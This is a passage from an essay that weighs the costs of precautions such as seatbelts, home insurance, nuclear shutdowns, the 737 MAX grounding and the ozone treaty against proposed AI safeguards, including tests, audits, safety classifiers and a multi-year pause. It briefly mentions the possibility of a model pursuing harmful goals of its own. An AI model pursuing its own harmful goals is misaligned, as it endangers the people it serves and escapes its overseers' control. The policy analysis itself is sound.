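Seatbelts added $206, in 2019 dollars, to the cost of an average new American car in the 2019 model year. All the safety equipment linked to the federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS) added $2,428, or about 9% of the price of a car. These figures come from *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons 2024), which bases its estimates mainly on studies in which contractors took cars apart and priced the components.

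Car crashes are a greater danger than fire. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, counted 22,713 deaths among people in passenger vehicles in 2024, about one for every 15,000 Americans. It estimates that seatbelts saved 14,955 lives in 2017, the latest year for which it has an annual estimate, and 404,000 from 1975 to 2019. NHTSA calculates the lives saved from the number of belted people killed and its estimates of how well belts protect.

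Those estimates are good evidence, and better than a simple comparison of belted and unbelted people would be. NHTSA estimates that belts reduce the risk of death by 45% in the front seat of a car and 60% in a light truck, which would make an unbelted person about two to two and a half times as likely to die. A simple comparison would suggest about eight times. According to NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025), 42% of the people killed in daytime crashes in 2023 were unbelted, among those whose belt use was known. Observers who watched daytime traffic that year saw only about 8% of people in front seats without a belt. The simple comparison is presumably higher because of differences between drivers, since people who don't wear belts are also more likely to speed or drink. NHTSA's estimates rely heavily on comparisons between people in the same vehicle in the same crash,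 which removes most of those differences.

Fastening a belt also takes time, about an hour and a half a year at five seconds a trip and three trips a day. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $30. The equipment costs less, about $14 a year if the car lasts 15 years. To be worth the total of $44, the belt must lower its user's yearly risk of death by about 4 in a million. In 2017, belts lowered the average American's risk by about 46 in a million, which easily justifies them even with a generous allowance for inconvenience.

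Car safety as a whole also looks like good value. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, at a cost of roughly $1 trillion. That is about $1.2 million per death prevented, without counting the injuries prevented. The agency values all the benefits at $17.3 trillion. It is assessing its own rules, but it would have to be overstating the benefits by a factor of about 17 for the costs to exceed them.

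### Home insurance

Home insurance costs far more than an alarm or a belt. The Consumer Federation of America, in *Overburdened* (2025), put a typical American homeowner's insurance premium at about $3,300 in 2024. Fewer than 7% of insured homes make a claim in a given year, according to an industry figure in Nationwide's *When was the last time you reviewed your insurance deductible?*

Regulators publish the *loss ratio*, the share of insurance premiums that insurers spend on claims. For home insurance in the United States it is often around two-thirds, though it varies a lot with storms and wildfires. At that ratio, customers pay about $1.50 for each dollar paid out in claims, the same 50% surcharge as for the homeowner with $400,000 in the earlier example. In return, the insurer pays to rebuild their house if it is destroyed, which they could not afford to do themselves.

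A $300,000 insurance payment clearly helps someone whose house has burned down, so no randomized trial is needed to show the benefit. Insurers' accounts record how much they paid.

### Five hundred prices for safety

The cost of saving a year of life varies very widely between measures, and smoke alarms and seatbelts are well toward the cheap end. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 measures that reduce the risk of early death in the United States, including medical treatments, safety devices and limits on pollution. They adjusted the original studies to make them as comparable as possible, then divided each measure's cost, minus any savings, by the number of years of life saved.

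The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved, in 1993 dollars. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for those that prevent injuries and $2.8 million for those that control toxic substances.

A law requiring people to wear seatbelts was among the cheapest measures, at $69 per year of life saved, partly because cars already had the belts and the law only had to get people to use them. Estimates for smoke detectors in homes ran from about $1,000 to $200,000 per year of life saved, depending on the study and on how many detectors people installed. The first detector in a house adds much more protection than the fourth, so the same device can be a bargain or fairly expensive.

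Valuing the life of someone with 40 years left at $10 million works out to about $250,000 per year. The median measure costs well under that per year of life saved, even after adjusting for inflation, while the median toxin control costs far more. The underlying studies varied in quality, and the comparison covered only measures that somebody had chosen to analyze, but these problems can't account for a range this large. Knowing that something is a safety measure is almost no help in judging whether it is worth its cost, and there is no reason to expect AI safety measures to vary less.

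### How the devices became cheap

The first battery-powered smoke alarms for homes cost about $125 in the early 1970s, or roughly $1,000 in today's money. Solid-state electronics then made them smaller and cheaper, manufacturers began mass-producing them, and building codes started to require them.

Airbags are a more precise example of costs falling with experience. Simons puts the cost of a driver's airbag at $529 in the mid-1980s and $185 in 2019, in 2019 dollars. Contractors took airbags apart in only some years, and the gaps are filled by assuming either steady declines or a standard learning curve, on which costs fall as total production grows. Between the mid-1980s and 2019, the system's weight fell from about 26 pounds to 4. Fewer than 1% of new cars had a driver's airbag in 1987, and all new cars had one ten years later.

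By contrast, the cost of the passenger's airbag rose from $156 in the mid-1990s to $180 in 2019, mostly because manufacturers had added sensors. Early passenger airbags could injure or kill children, especially babies in rear-facing seats, and from 1995 NHTSA let manufacturers fit off switches in vehicles with no suitable back seat. The danger to children was a countervailing risk in Graham and Wiener's sense. Engineers eventually reduced it, but the cost of the solution offset the savings from mass production.

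Carmakers resisted many safety measures. After Ford promoted seatbelts and padded dashboards in 1956 and lost ground to Chevrolet, many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. In 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca complained to President Nixon at the White House about safety rules, including the planned airbag requirement. The Supreme Court later called the industry's long campaign against the airbag "the regulatory equivalent of war". The Reagan administration dropped a later version of the requirement in 1981. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Court found that the government had not justified its decision.

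Most new cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. The device was not very expensive, but people hated it, partly because a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. In October 1974, Congress ended the interlock requirement and prohibited NHTSA from requiring a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Every new car had belts by then, yet in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore them. State laws requiring belt use, beginning with New York's in 1984, did much to raise that share, and 91.3% of people in front seats wore belts in 2025.

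Insurers also helped by funding Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and by setting up, in 1959, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rated cars for crash protection and lobbied for airbags. Trout and colleagues, who work for or advise a company that wants to underwrite AI, see these bodies as a model for AI and say that the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Its share of that fall is hard to estimate because roads, medicine and driving laws improved too. But testing bodies can make a precaution less of a nuisance in ways that buyers don't see. Ahrens describes a new Underwriters' Laboratories standard that requires alarms to ignore ordinary cooking while still responding quickly to burning foam, so fewer people should take out the battery.

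Everyday precautions became cheap through decades of production, regulation and testing. Some AI precautions might also become cheaper. Outside testing of models, for example, should cost less as evaluators gain experience and share their methods. A pause is different because its main drawback is the delay itself, and there is no obvious way to make a year's delay less burdensome.

### What people do when the premium rises

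Earthquake insurance in California is close to a natural test of how much people will pay to protect themselves against an unlikely disaster. Insurers there must offer earthquake cover to anyone who buys home insurance. The 1994 Northridge earthquake caused them far larger losses than they had planned for, and later policies had higher prices, less generous cover and deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) of around 15% of the home's insured value. The share of insured homeowners with earthquake cover fell from about a third in the mid-1990s to about one in eight a decade later, although the risk of an earthquake had not fallen. Price was not the only reason, since the policies had also become worse and memories of Northridge had faded. But most insured homeowners evidently decided that this precaution was not worth the price.

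Ordinary home insurance is under similar pressure. The Consumer Federation of America found that typical premiums rose by 24% between 2021 and 2024. Its earlier report *Exposed* (2024) estimated that about 7% of American homeowners, some 6 million households, had no home insurance, and that those with incomes below $50,000 were about twice as likely as others to go without. Mortgage lenders require insurance, so the people who can drop it mostly own their homes outright. Many of them have few other resources, so the households that give up insurance often include those that need it most.

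People make the opposite mistake with small losses and overinsure. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, Sydnor (2010) found that home insurance customers who chose a $500 deductible instead of $1,000 typically paid about $100 a year extra. Fewer than one in twenty made a claim each year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 on average. Ordinary caution can't explain the difference, because a homeowner with $400,000 in wealth and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would pay only about four cents more than the expected $25. Sydnor found that a standard model could fit the choices only if people were implausibly averse to risk.

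Recent results are similar. Insurance.com's *How to choose a homeowners insurance deductible* reports that raising a deductible from $500 to $2,500 saves an average of $512 a year. If the yearly chance of a claim is 7%, the lower deductible is worth at most $140 a year on average. That gap is large, though the prices are a comparison site's quotes, and insurers may charge less for high deductibles partly because the customers who choose them make fewer claims.

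This evidence weakens the everyday argument's claim that sensible people already guard against unlikely harms. They do so reliably when the precaution is cheap, familiar or compulsory. When it is expensive and the disaster is rare, many go without, including some who overpay for a lower deductible to avoid losing $500. Their behavior doesn't show that either choice is right, so common practice is a poor guide to how much anyone should pay for a costly precaution against AI.

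### Detecting a fire and leaving the building

A $20 smoke alarm only gives a warning, and its owner must then decide how to respond. At home, responding to a false alarm is usually a minor inconvenience, such as opening a window or spending a few minutes on the lawn. Evacuating a hospital may mean moving patients on ventilators, some of whom could die on the way. Hospital managers should be just as willing as a family to buy detectors, but they need much better evidence before they evacuate the building.

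The rate of false alarms matters much more when the response is expensive. In the 2010 poll, about thirteen people reported alarms set off by cooking, smoking or steam for every one who reported being alerted to a real fire. A family can tolerate that ratio, but a hospital couldn't if it evacuated for every alarm.

Among the AI proposals, incident reports, outside testing and embedded evaluators are like smoke detectors, while a multi-year halt is like evacuating the building. The record of household smoke alarms supports adopting the detection measures, provided somebody maintains them and acts on what they find. It offers much less support for a halt before those measures have detected a danger.

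Advocates of an early pause can reply that a smoke detector helps only if there is time to get out. People may have less than two minutes to escape once the alarm sounds, according to the Orange County Fire Authority. A family can get out that quickly, but the United States and China could not negotiate and verify a halt to AI development nearly as fast. An alarm for AI would therefore have to go off long before the danger was obvious, when the evidence was weakest and a false alarm most likely. Each false alarm could delay progress by months or years.

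## Costly precautions of the past

Governments and scientists have sometimes halted a whole industry or field of research to prevent a harm that might never have happened. Some of these halts cost little and ended within months, but others cost billions a year and probably killed people.

### Nuclear shutdowns that cost lives

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany, which has no comparable tsunami risk, closed about half its nuclear capacity that year because it feared a serious accident of its own. It shut its last three reactors in 2023.

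Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains how the team estimated what German power stations would have done if the reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning algorithm on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and grid limits, then compared scenarios with and without the closures. Coal and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

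The best-known death toll, about 1,100 a year, comes from an earlier version of the study. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, the researchers combined the change in output at each fossil-fuel plant with the number of people living nearby and published estimates of the pollution's harm. They counted only people in Germany, although pollution crosses borders. They valued each life at $7.9 million, so 1,100 deaths would cost $8.7 billion a year. Deaths alone would then account for almost all of the upper estimate in the published range, which suggests that the later estimates imply fewer deaths, perhaps several hundred a year. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives a higher figure of 24,000 deaths in total, or about 1,600 a year, but WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power.

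A rough calculation gives the expected cost of the accidents that Germany avoided. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors have about a 1-in-700 chance of such an accident each year. The Japanese government has put the cost of Fukushima at roughly $200 billion, so the expected loss is a little under $300 million a year. An accident would have to be more than ten times as likely, or as costly, for the closures to be worth even the lowest estimate of their cost. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger considerably to think the phase-out worthwhile.

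However, the 2011 decision did less damage when compared with the schedule in a 2002 law, which already required the reactors to close. The government had extended their lives only in late 2010. The closures also reduced the amount of nuclear waste to store, a benefit that is hard to value. Even so, I doubt that either point is enough to close a gap this large.

Still, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests this is partly because many people remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

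After the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear plants stopped operating one by one, and for almost two years from September 2013 none were running. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

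Electricity prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, in places by as much as 38%, so the researchers could separate the effect of prices from other effects of the disaster. They estimated how much less electricity people used because of higher prices, then whether cold weather became more deadly where prices had risen. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper by the same economists, estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. The estimate covered only 21 large cities, with a little over a quarter of Japan's population, and did not include deaths from the additional air pollution. By comparison, Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

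This doesn't show that Japan was wrong to stop every reactor. The accident had just revealed that Japan's safety rules were inadequate, and a second accident could have been worse. But the death toll depended on how the country paid for the precaution. If the government had covered the increase in winter heating bills, taxpayers would have borne more of the cost and fewer people might have died of cold.

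### The ash cloud and the 737 MAX

On April 14, 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent a plume of unusually fine ash toward Europe. Aviation authorities had good reason to worry, because airliners had flown into volcanic ash in 1982 and 1989 and lost power in all four engines, although both crews restarted them and landed. The rule in 2010 was to avoid ash altogether, so the authorities closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days.

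The economic losses are fairly well documented. Australian Aviation's *Ash disruptions cost world US$5bn* (2010) reports an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics that the world lost $4.7 billion of output, including $2.6 billion in Europe. The aircraft manufacturer Airbus commissioned the study and had some interest in showing how much the world depends on flying, but the estimate is not obviously inflated. IATA (2010), the airlines' trade association, estimated that airlines lost $1.7 billion in revenue, and airlines also had to house stranded passengers. People far from the ash lost money too. The Hindu reported that Kenyan flower traders couldn't get their products to Europe.

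CIMunity's *Study* reports that over 100,000 fewer flights crossed European airspace that week than the week before. If a life is valued at $10 million, preventing 470 expected deaths justifies a loss of $4.7 billion. Assuming an average of 150 people per flight, the closure was worth its cost if the ash would have brought down about three of those 100,000 flights.

Airlines said at the time that closing the airspace after the Eyjafjallajokull eruption was unnecessary. Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues (2011), in *Characterization of Eyjafjallajokull Volcanic Ash Particles*, examined ash collected soon after the eruption and found it especially sharp and abrasive, even after two weeks of stirring in water. They concluded that it could have sandblasted windows and stopped engines, and that the decision to close the airspace was "well grounded", as FlightGlobal reported. This supports the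 decision on the first day, when nobody knew how much ash an engine could withstand. It is weaker evidence for keeping the airspace closed on the fifth day, because the danger also depends on how much ash is in the air.

The airspace reopened once regulators and engine makers agreed on an ash concentration that engines could tolerate, initially 2 milligrams per cubic meter. It took a week of closure to force that agreement, though the industry could have worked out a limit years earlier for much less. A year later, another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted more powerfully. *Grímsvötn 2011 (Part 2)* explains that the old rules would have closed London's airports again, whereas the new ones largely confined cancellations to northern Britain.

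The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted far longer. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automated system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA still let the aircraft fly, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash.

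The FAA allowed flights again after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and pilots had a new training program. Chinese airlines waited until 2023. In January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at $18.6 billion, mostly from compensating airlines and slowing production.

At $10 million per life, that sum is worth paying to prevent about 1,860 deaths, or 11 crashes like the first two. The repair may well have prevented that many over the decades, but the grounding itself prevented only the crashes that would have happened while Boeing was working on it. The FAA's lifetime estimate implies about one crash or fewer in 20 months. If crashes had continued at the rate of the five months up to March 2019, there would have been about eight, and more as the fleet grew. So it isn't obvious that the lives saved were enough to justify the cost of the grounding. Even so,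 the grounding seems hard to object to, because passengers could take other aircraft and the company that had designed the faulty system paid a large part of the bill.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics, and that it would escape from the laboratory. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments with new combinations of genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments with DNA from viruses that cause tumors in animals. The letter also called for an international meeting early in 1975 to decide what to do next.

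As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the moratorium, which lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to replace it with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. Most experiments could go ahead in suitable laboratories, but the riskier ones had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside. A few of the most dangerous remained off limits.

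Nobody seems to have measured how much the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments set back research. The effect was probably small, because it delayed the experiments by only a few months, in a field with few laboratories and no products. The rules that followed were a greater burden. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a military laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene under the containment that the American rules required. Competitors at Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and succeeded first.

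Later experiments suggested the original fears were exaggerated. Researchers put DNA from a tumor-causing mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and found that the risk of infection was far lower than from the virus itself. The US government then relaxed its rules. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the whole episode had been a mistake.

The moratorium produced little of this evidence, because the decisive tests came years after it ended. It gave the scientists time to devise a way of working that would be tolerably safe even if their fears were correct. That was a useful result for a seven-month halt, but it would have been too little for a halt of ten years.

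### Phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and nonflammable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987, before scientists had firmly established what caused the hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the main CFCs by half. As the evidence grew stronger, they agreed to phase them out.

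A Canadian government study in 1997 estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost around $200 billion worldwide over seven decades, and that the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials alone would be about twice that. The health benefits are larger still. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the protocol and its later amendments will prevent 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That figure comes from a model in which CFC use keeps growing without the protocol, so it depends on assumptions about what people would have done. But the chemistry is well understood, and instruments have recorded the decline of the chemicals and the first signs of recovery in the ozone layer.

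Poorer countries objected because they had caused little of the damage and needed cheap refrigeration. The protocol therefore gave them ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 richer countries paid into a fund that has since provided about $4 billion to help them switch. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't gain much by refusing to sign.

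Compliance was also fairly easy to check. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public.

Many of the replacements adopted during the phase-out turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

### How accurate forecasts of cost have been

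CFCs also proved cheaper to replace than the US government had expected. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) tested whether such overestimates are common by comparing regulators' cost forecasts for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules with later estimates of their actual costs. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only 3. The study used regulators' forecasts because companies facing a new rule have a motive to exaggerate its cost, as carmakers' resistance to seatbelts and airbags may suggest.

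An earlier draft, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), describes some overestimates that arose because complying turned out to be easier or cheaper than expected. In 1986, when analysts estimated the cost of replacing CFCs, nobody had a commercial way of making the compound that most new American cars would use in their air conditioners from 1991. Industry had warned that cutting sulfur dioxide from power stations could cost $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. Officials once expected a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers adapted and had to destroy three.

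Other rules were cheap because they did less than regulators had intended. The steel industry spent much less than expected on a rule to protect coke-oven workers, mainly because many companies didn't fully comply. In other cases, regulators had overestimated how much pollution there was to remove, so the rules cost less but also achieved less. Harrington and colleagues found that federal regulators had overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they had underestimated it. Costs per unit were consistently lower than forecast only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let companies look for the cheapest solution.

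The way officials prepare forecasts also raises cost estimates. They sometimes estimate the highest plausible cost instead of the average, and they may soften a rule at the last minute without revising the estimate. Companies complain when an estimate is too low but have little reason to correct one that is too high.

*A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and reports similar causes. Cost forecasts were wrong most often because analysts misjudged what would have happened without the rule or overlooked new technology. Analysts can also expect too much of new technology. The EPA's biofuel mandate assumed that advanced fuels would arrive sooner than they did, and in 2013 the price of biofuel credits at times exceeded the agency's cost estimates by up to 1,400%.

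The evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. Harrington and colleagues could include only rules that someone had studied in detail afterward, and economists especially like to study market-based rules, which tend to turn out cheap. They counted a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25% of the later estimate. That estimate is also uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Only a few of the studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed measured a rule's total cost.

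A more serious problem with applying these results to AI is that the studies compare only direct costs, such as buying and running equipment. They leave out discouraged investment and slower innovation, which Harrington and colleagues list among the costs that regulators do not normally count. Those would make up most of the cost of a pause in AI development. A history of overestimating the cost of filters is therefore only weak evidence that people are overestimating the cost of a pause. And if a pause cost less than expected because companies evaded it, it would also provide less protection.

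### Comparing the cases

The six cases differ on four points that seem to matter for an AI pause:

| Case | Length | Test for ending it | Substitutes | Were the payers also protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear phase-out | Permanent | None | Coal and imports at once, renewables more slowly | Partly; people near coal plants breathed more pollution |
| Japanese reactor shutdown | About four years to the first lasting restart; many reactors much longer | New safety standards from 2013 | Imported fossil fuels, at a higher price | Partly; people who couldn't afford heating were worst hit |
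| Ash cloud | About six days | A safe ash concentration, agreed during the closure | Trains and ships, too slow for some freight | Passengers were; Kenyan flower traders were not |
| 737 MAX | 20 months in the United States | Specific repairs and pilot training | Other aircraft | Mostly not; Boeing and airlines paid to protect passengers and crews |
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months | No precise test, but a meeting planned for early the next year | Other experiments | Largely, since laboratory workers faced the most immediate danger |
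| Ozone | Permanent | None, but regular scientific reviews | New chemicals within a few years | Yes, with help for poorer countries |

A short halt is less of a burden than a long one, but length matters less than whether people have a good substitute. The phase-outs of CFCs and of German nuclear power are both permanent. Hardly anyone misses CFCs, because good substitutes replaced them, but for years Germany replaced its reactors partly with coal, which killed people more predictably than the reactors did.

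A test for ending a precaution helps only if someone can meet it. Boeing knew which system had failed and could fix it. Japanese utilities also had a published standard to meet, but inspections, lawsuits and the need for local consent kept many reactors shut for a decade or more. The ash closure began without a usable test. It ended quickly in part because airlines were losing hundreds of millions of dollars a day and pressed regulators to find one.

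Who a precaution harms also affects how long it lasts and whether anyone notices the harm. Airlines could count their losses from the ash cloud daily and complained immediately. The people who died from German coal smoke or in cold Japanese homes did not know why they were dying, and economists found these deaths in the statistics years later.

### What the cases can't show

These six cases are famous, and researchers had the data to study most of them, so they are not a random sample. The list omits forgotten precautions and those that governments considered and rejected, some of which would have saved lives. Choosing other cases would give a different impression. The Covid-19 lockdowns, for example, cost far more than any of these measures, and people still disagree about how much of that loss was worthwhile.

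When a harm never happens, it is also hard to tell whether the precautions against it were needed. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might misread the new date. Very little went wrong, which could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger had been exaggerated. The best evidence comes from comparisons. Some countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. This suggests that at least some of the money was wasted, though these countries may have benefited from software that others had already fixed.

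Similar comparisons are possible for several of the six cases. Researchers could test the ash, inspect the aircraft's software, infect mice and measure chemicals in the air. With human extinction, there would be no second country to compare. If everyone was still alive when a pause ended, its supporters and critics could still disagree about whether it had worked or been pointless, because survival alone would be consistent with both views.

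### Where an AI pause fits

The pause on recombinant DNA research is probably the closest precedent for a short AI pause. The feared harm was hypothetical, and the experts who raised the alarm would have to stop their own work. The other five measures followed visible damage or known failures. Anthropic's six-week delay and the proposed waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would be shorter than the seven-month pause before Asilomar. But biologists in 1974 had no products to sell and no investors, and few expected to lose much by waiting. AI companies earn billions of dollars a quarter from their models, so voluntary compliance would be much harder to maintain.

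A multi-year international halt to AI development would resemble the ozone agreement in scale but Japan's shutdown in the losses it imposed. It would need nearly every important country to take part, and the ozone fund is a precedent for paying those that would otherwise refuse. But air sampling, which can detect banned CFCs, could not detect a secret training run. There would also be no equivalent of the new refrigerants. Existing models would be a good substitute for many purposes, but they could not find a cure that required a more capable model, and some patients who needed such a cure would die before benefiting from the halt's protection.

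The largest difference is that an AI pause has no clear test for when to end it. Engine makers could say how much ash was too much, and Boeing could show that its software no longer relied on one sensor. Nobody can yet measure whether a model more capable than today's would be safe. Amodei's hope that a year or two of extra alignment work would greatly reduce the risk is a reasonable argument for slowing down, but it gives a regulator no way to decide when to end the pause. Without a test, a pause could end when the companies lose patience, as the ash closure might have, or continue long after the evidence had changed, as in Germany. A review planned in advance, like the meeting Berg's letter called for, would make an overlong pause less likely, but the reviewers would have to decide with whatever they had learned by then.

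## What AI precautions would cost in money and growth

Publishing a safety report takes an AI company some staff time. Halting its research for two years could cost the company most of its market value and leave everyone else poorer than they would have been. Both estimates are rough, but errors matter mainly for the pause, because measures like the report would be cheap even if their estimated costs were too low.

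### Reports, tests and audits

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the cheap measures in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. These laws would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and the rules they give their models, to test whether their models could carry out mass-casualty attacks, and to tell the government if they could. They would also bar developers from punishing whistleblowers.

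Alexander estimated the cost of the tests from the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would be in complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested an overall figure of 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, the demands he expected next.

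On Alexander's figures, 1% to 2% of the cost of a training run comes to between $250 million and $1.5 billion for each frontier model. The upper figure is about $11 per American household, roughly the price of a basic smoke alarm. At $10 million per life, it would be worth paying if it lowered every American's risk of death by 1 in 2.3 million. The 1% is only an informal guess by insiders, and Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten. But even spending 10% of a $75 billion training run would break even if it lowered that risk by about 1 in 450,000.

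His estimate leaves out a full pause and rules for the businesses that use AI. He thinks those rules could do more damage. Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, would have made schools, hospitals and employers assess their AI systems for discrimination every year and hear appeals from the people affected. A small business may decide not to use AI rather than pay the fixed cost of complying, which a company that spends billions on training can easily absorb.

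Official European estimates also suggest that rules cost proportionally more for small systems. In 2021 the European Commission forecast that its AI Act would cost the supplier of an average "high-risk" system, worth about €170,000, between €6,000 and €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. Users might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The researchers whose figures it used objected that this estimate assumed companies would do none of the required work without the law.

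If the Act resembles the rules that Harrington and colleagues studied, these forecasts of direct costs are more likely to be too high than too low. But they don't count useful products that nobody launches because of the paperwork.

### The running cost of safeguards

Some safeguards use computing power for as long as a model is in service. Classifiers, for example, are programs that check conversations and block requests such as those for help with making weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model. A year later, it reported that a redesigned version added about 1%, because its first check uses little computing power and only suspicious exchanges get a closer look. The cost fell much faster than the airbag's, but these classifiers guard against misuse by people and do little about a model that pursues harmful goals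 of its own.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power and let an auditor check the figures. In their illustrative example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to making its models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 4% to other research, including safety. The company could slow down by reassigning chips to different work. In a slower version of the example, the share for making models more capable falls to 19%, while serving customers rises to 51%, and classifiers and other research rise to 11% each.

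A company that did this would need to buy very little, and customers would pay for some of the computing power it moved, so almost the whole premium is the cost of the delay. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

### What a pause might do to share prices

In May 2026, a private investor who held AI stocks published a model of a much stricter measure. The model assumes that an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, cutting spending on training by 90% and slowing improvements in capabilities to a fifth of their normal speed. Companies use some of the spare computing power to run existing models, which become cheaper. After the two years, regulators allow AI to improve at half the rate it would have reached without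 them.

The cost depends heavily on what the pause interrupts. The model assumes that economic growth would otherwise rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040. The investor offers this mainly as a guess at what markets would believe in 2028. On these assumptions, share prices change as follows:

| | At once | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chipmakers | −56.2% | −49.5% |
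| Companies selling AI applications | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Large cloud companies | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 as a whole | −27.8% | −17.6% |

A one-year pause would cause an immediate fall of 27.5% in the S&P 500, a two-year pause 27.8%, and a four-year pause 29.6%. The length matters so little because most of the loss comes after the pause. With a two-year pause, AI companies would lose about $1.8 trillion of revenue during the pause, but in 2040 alone they would earn $175 trillion less than they would have without it. The pause years account for only about 0.3% of all the revenue lost by 2040, before discounting. Part of the immediate fall also comes from panic, as frightened investors sell and lenders demand repayment, which would happen whatever the length of the pause.

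Changing the rules that follow the pause has a larger effect. The index falls by 24.5% if regulators allow AI to improve at 75% of its unregulated rate, and by 30.3% if they allow only 30%. The model therefore mostly measures the cost of permanent regulation. A two-year pause followed by a return to full speed might do much less damage.

The investor calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and they are bold. Without a pause, AI revenue reaches $200 trillion in 2040, far more than the world now produces in a year. The fall ranges from 18.9% to 35.9%, depending on how much the economy depends on AI and how much AI's value depends on new training, but all of these variations assume similarly explosive growth.

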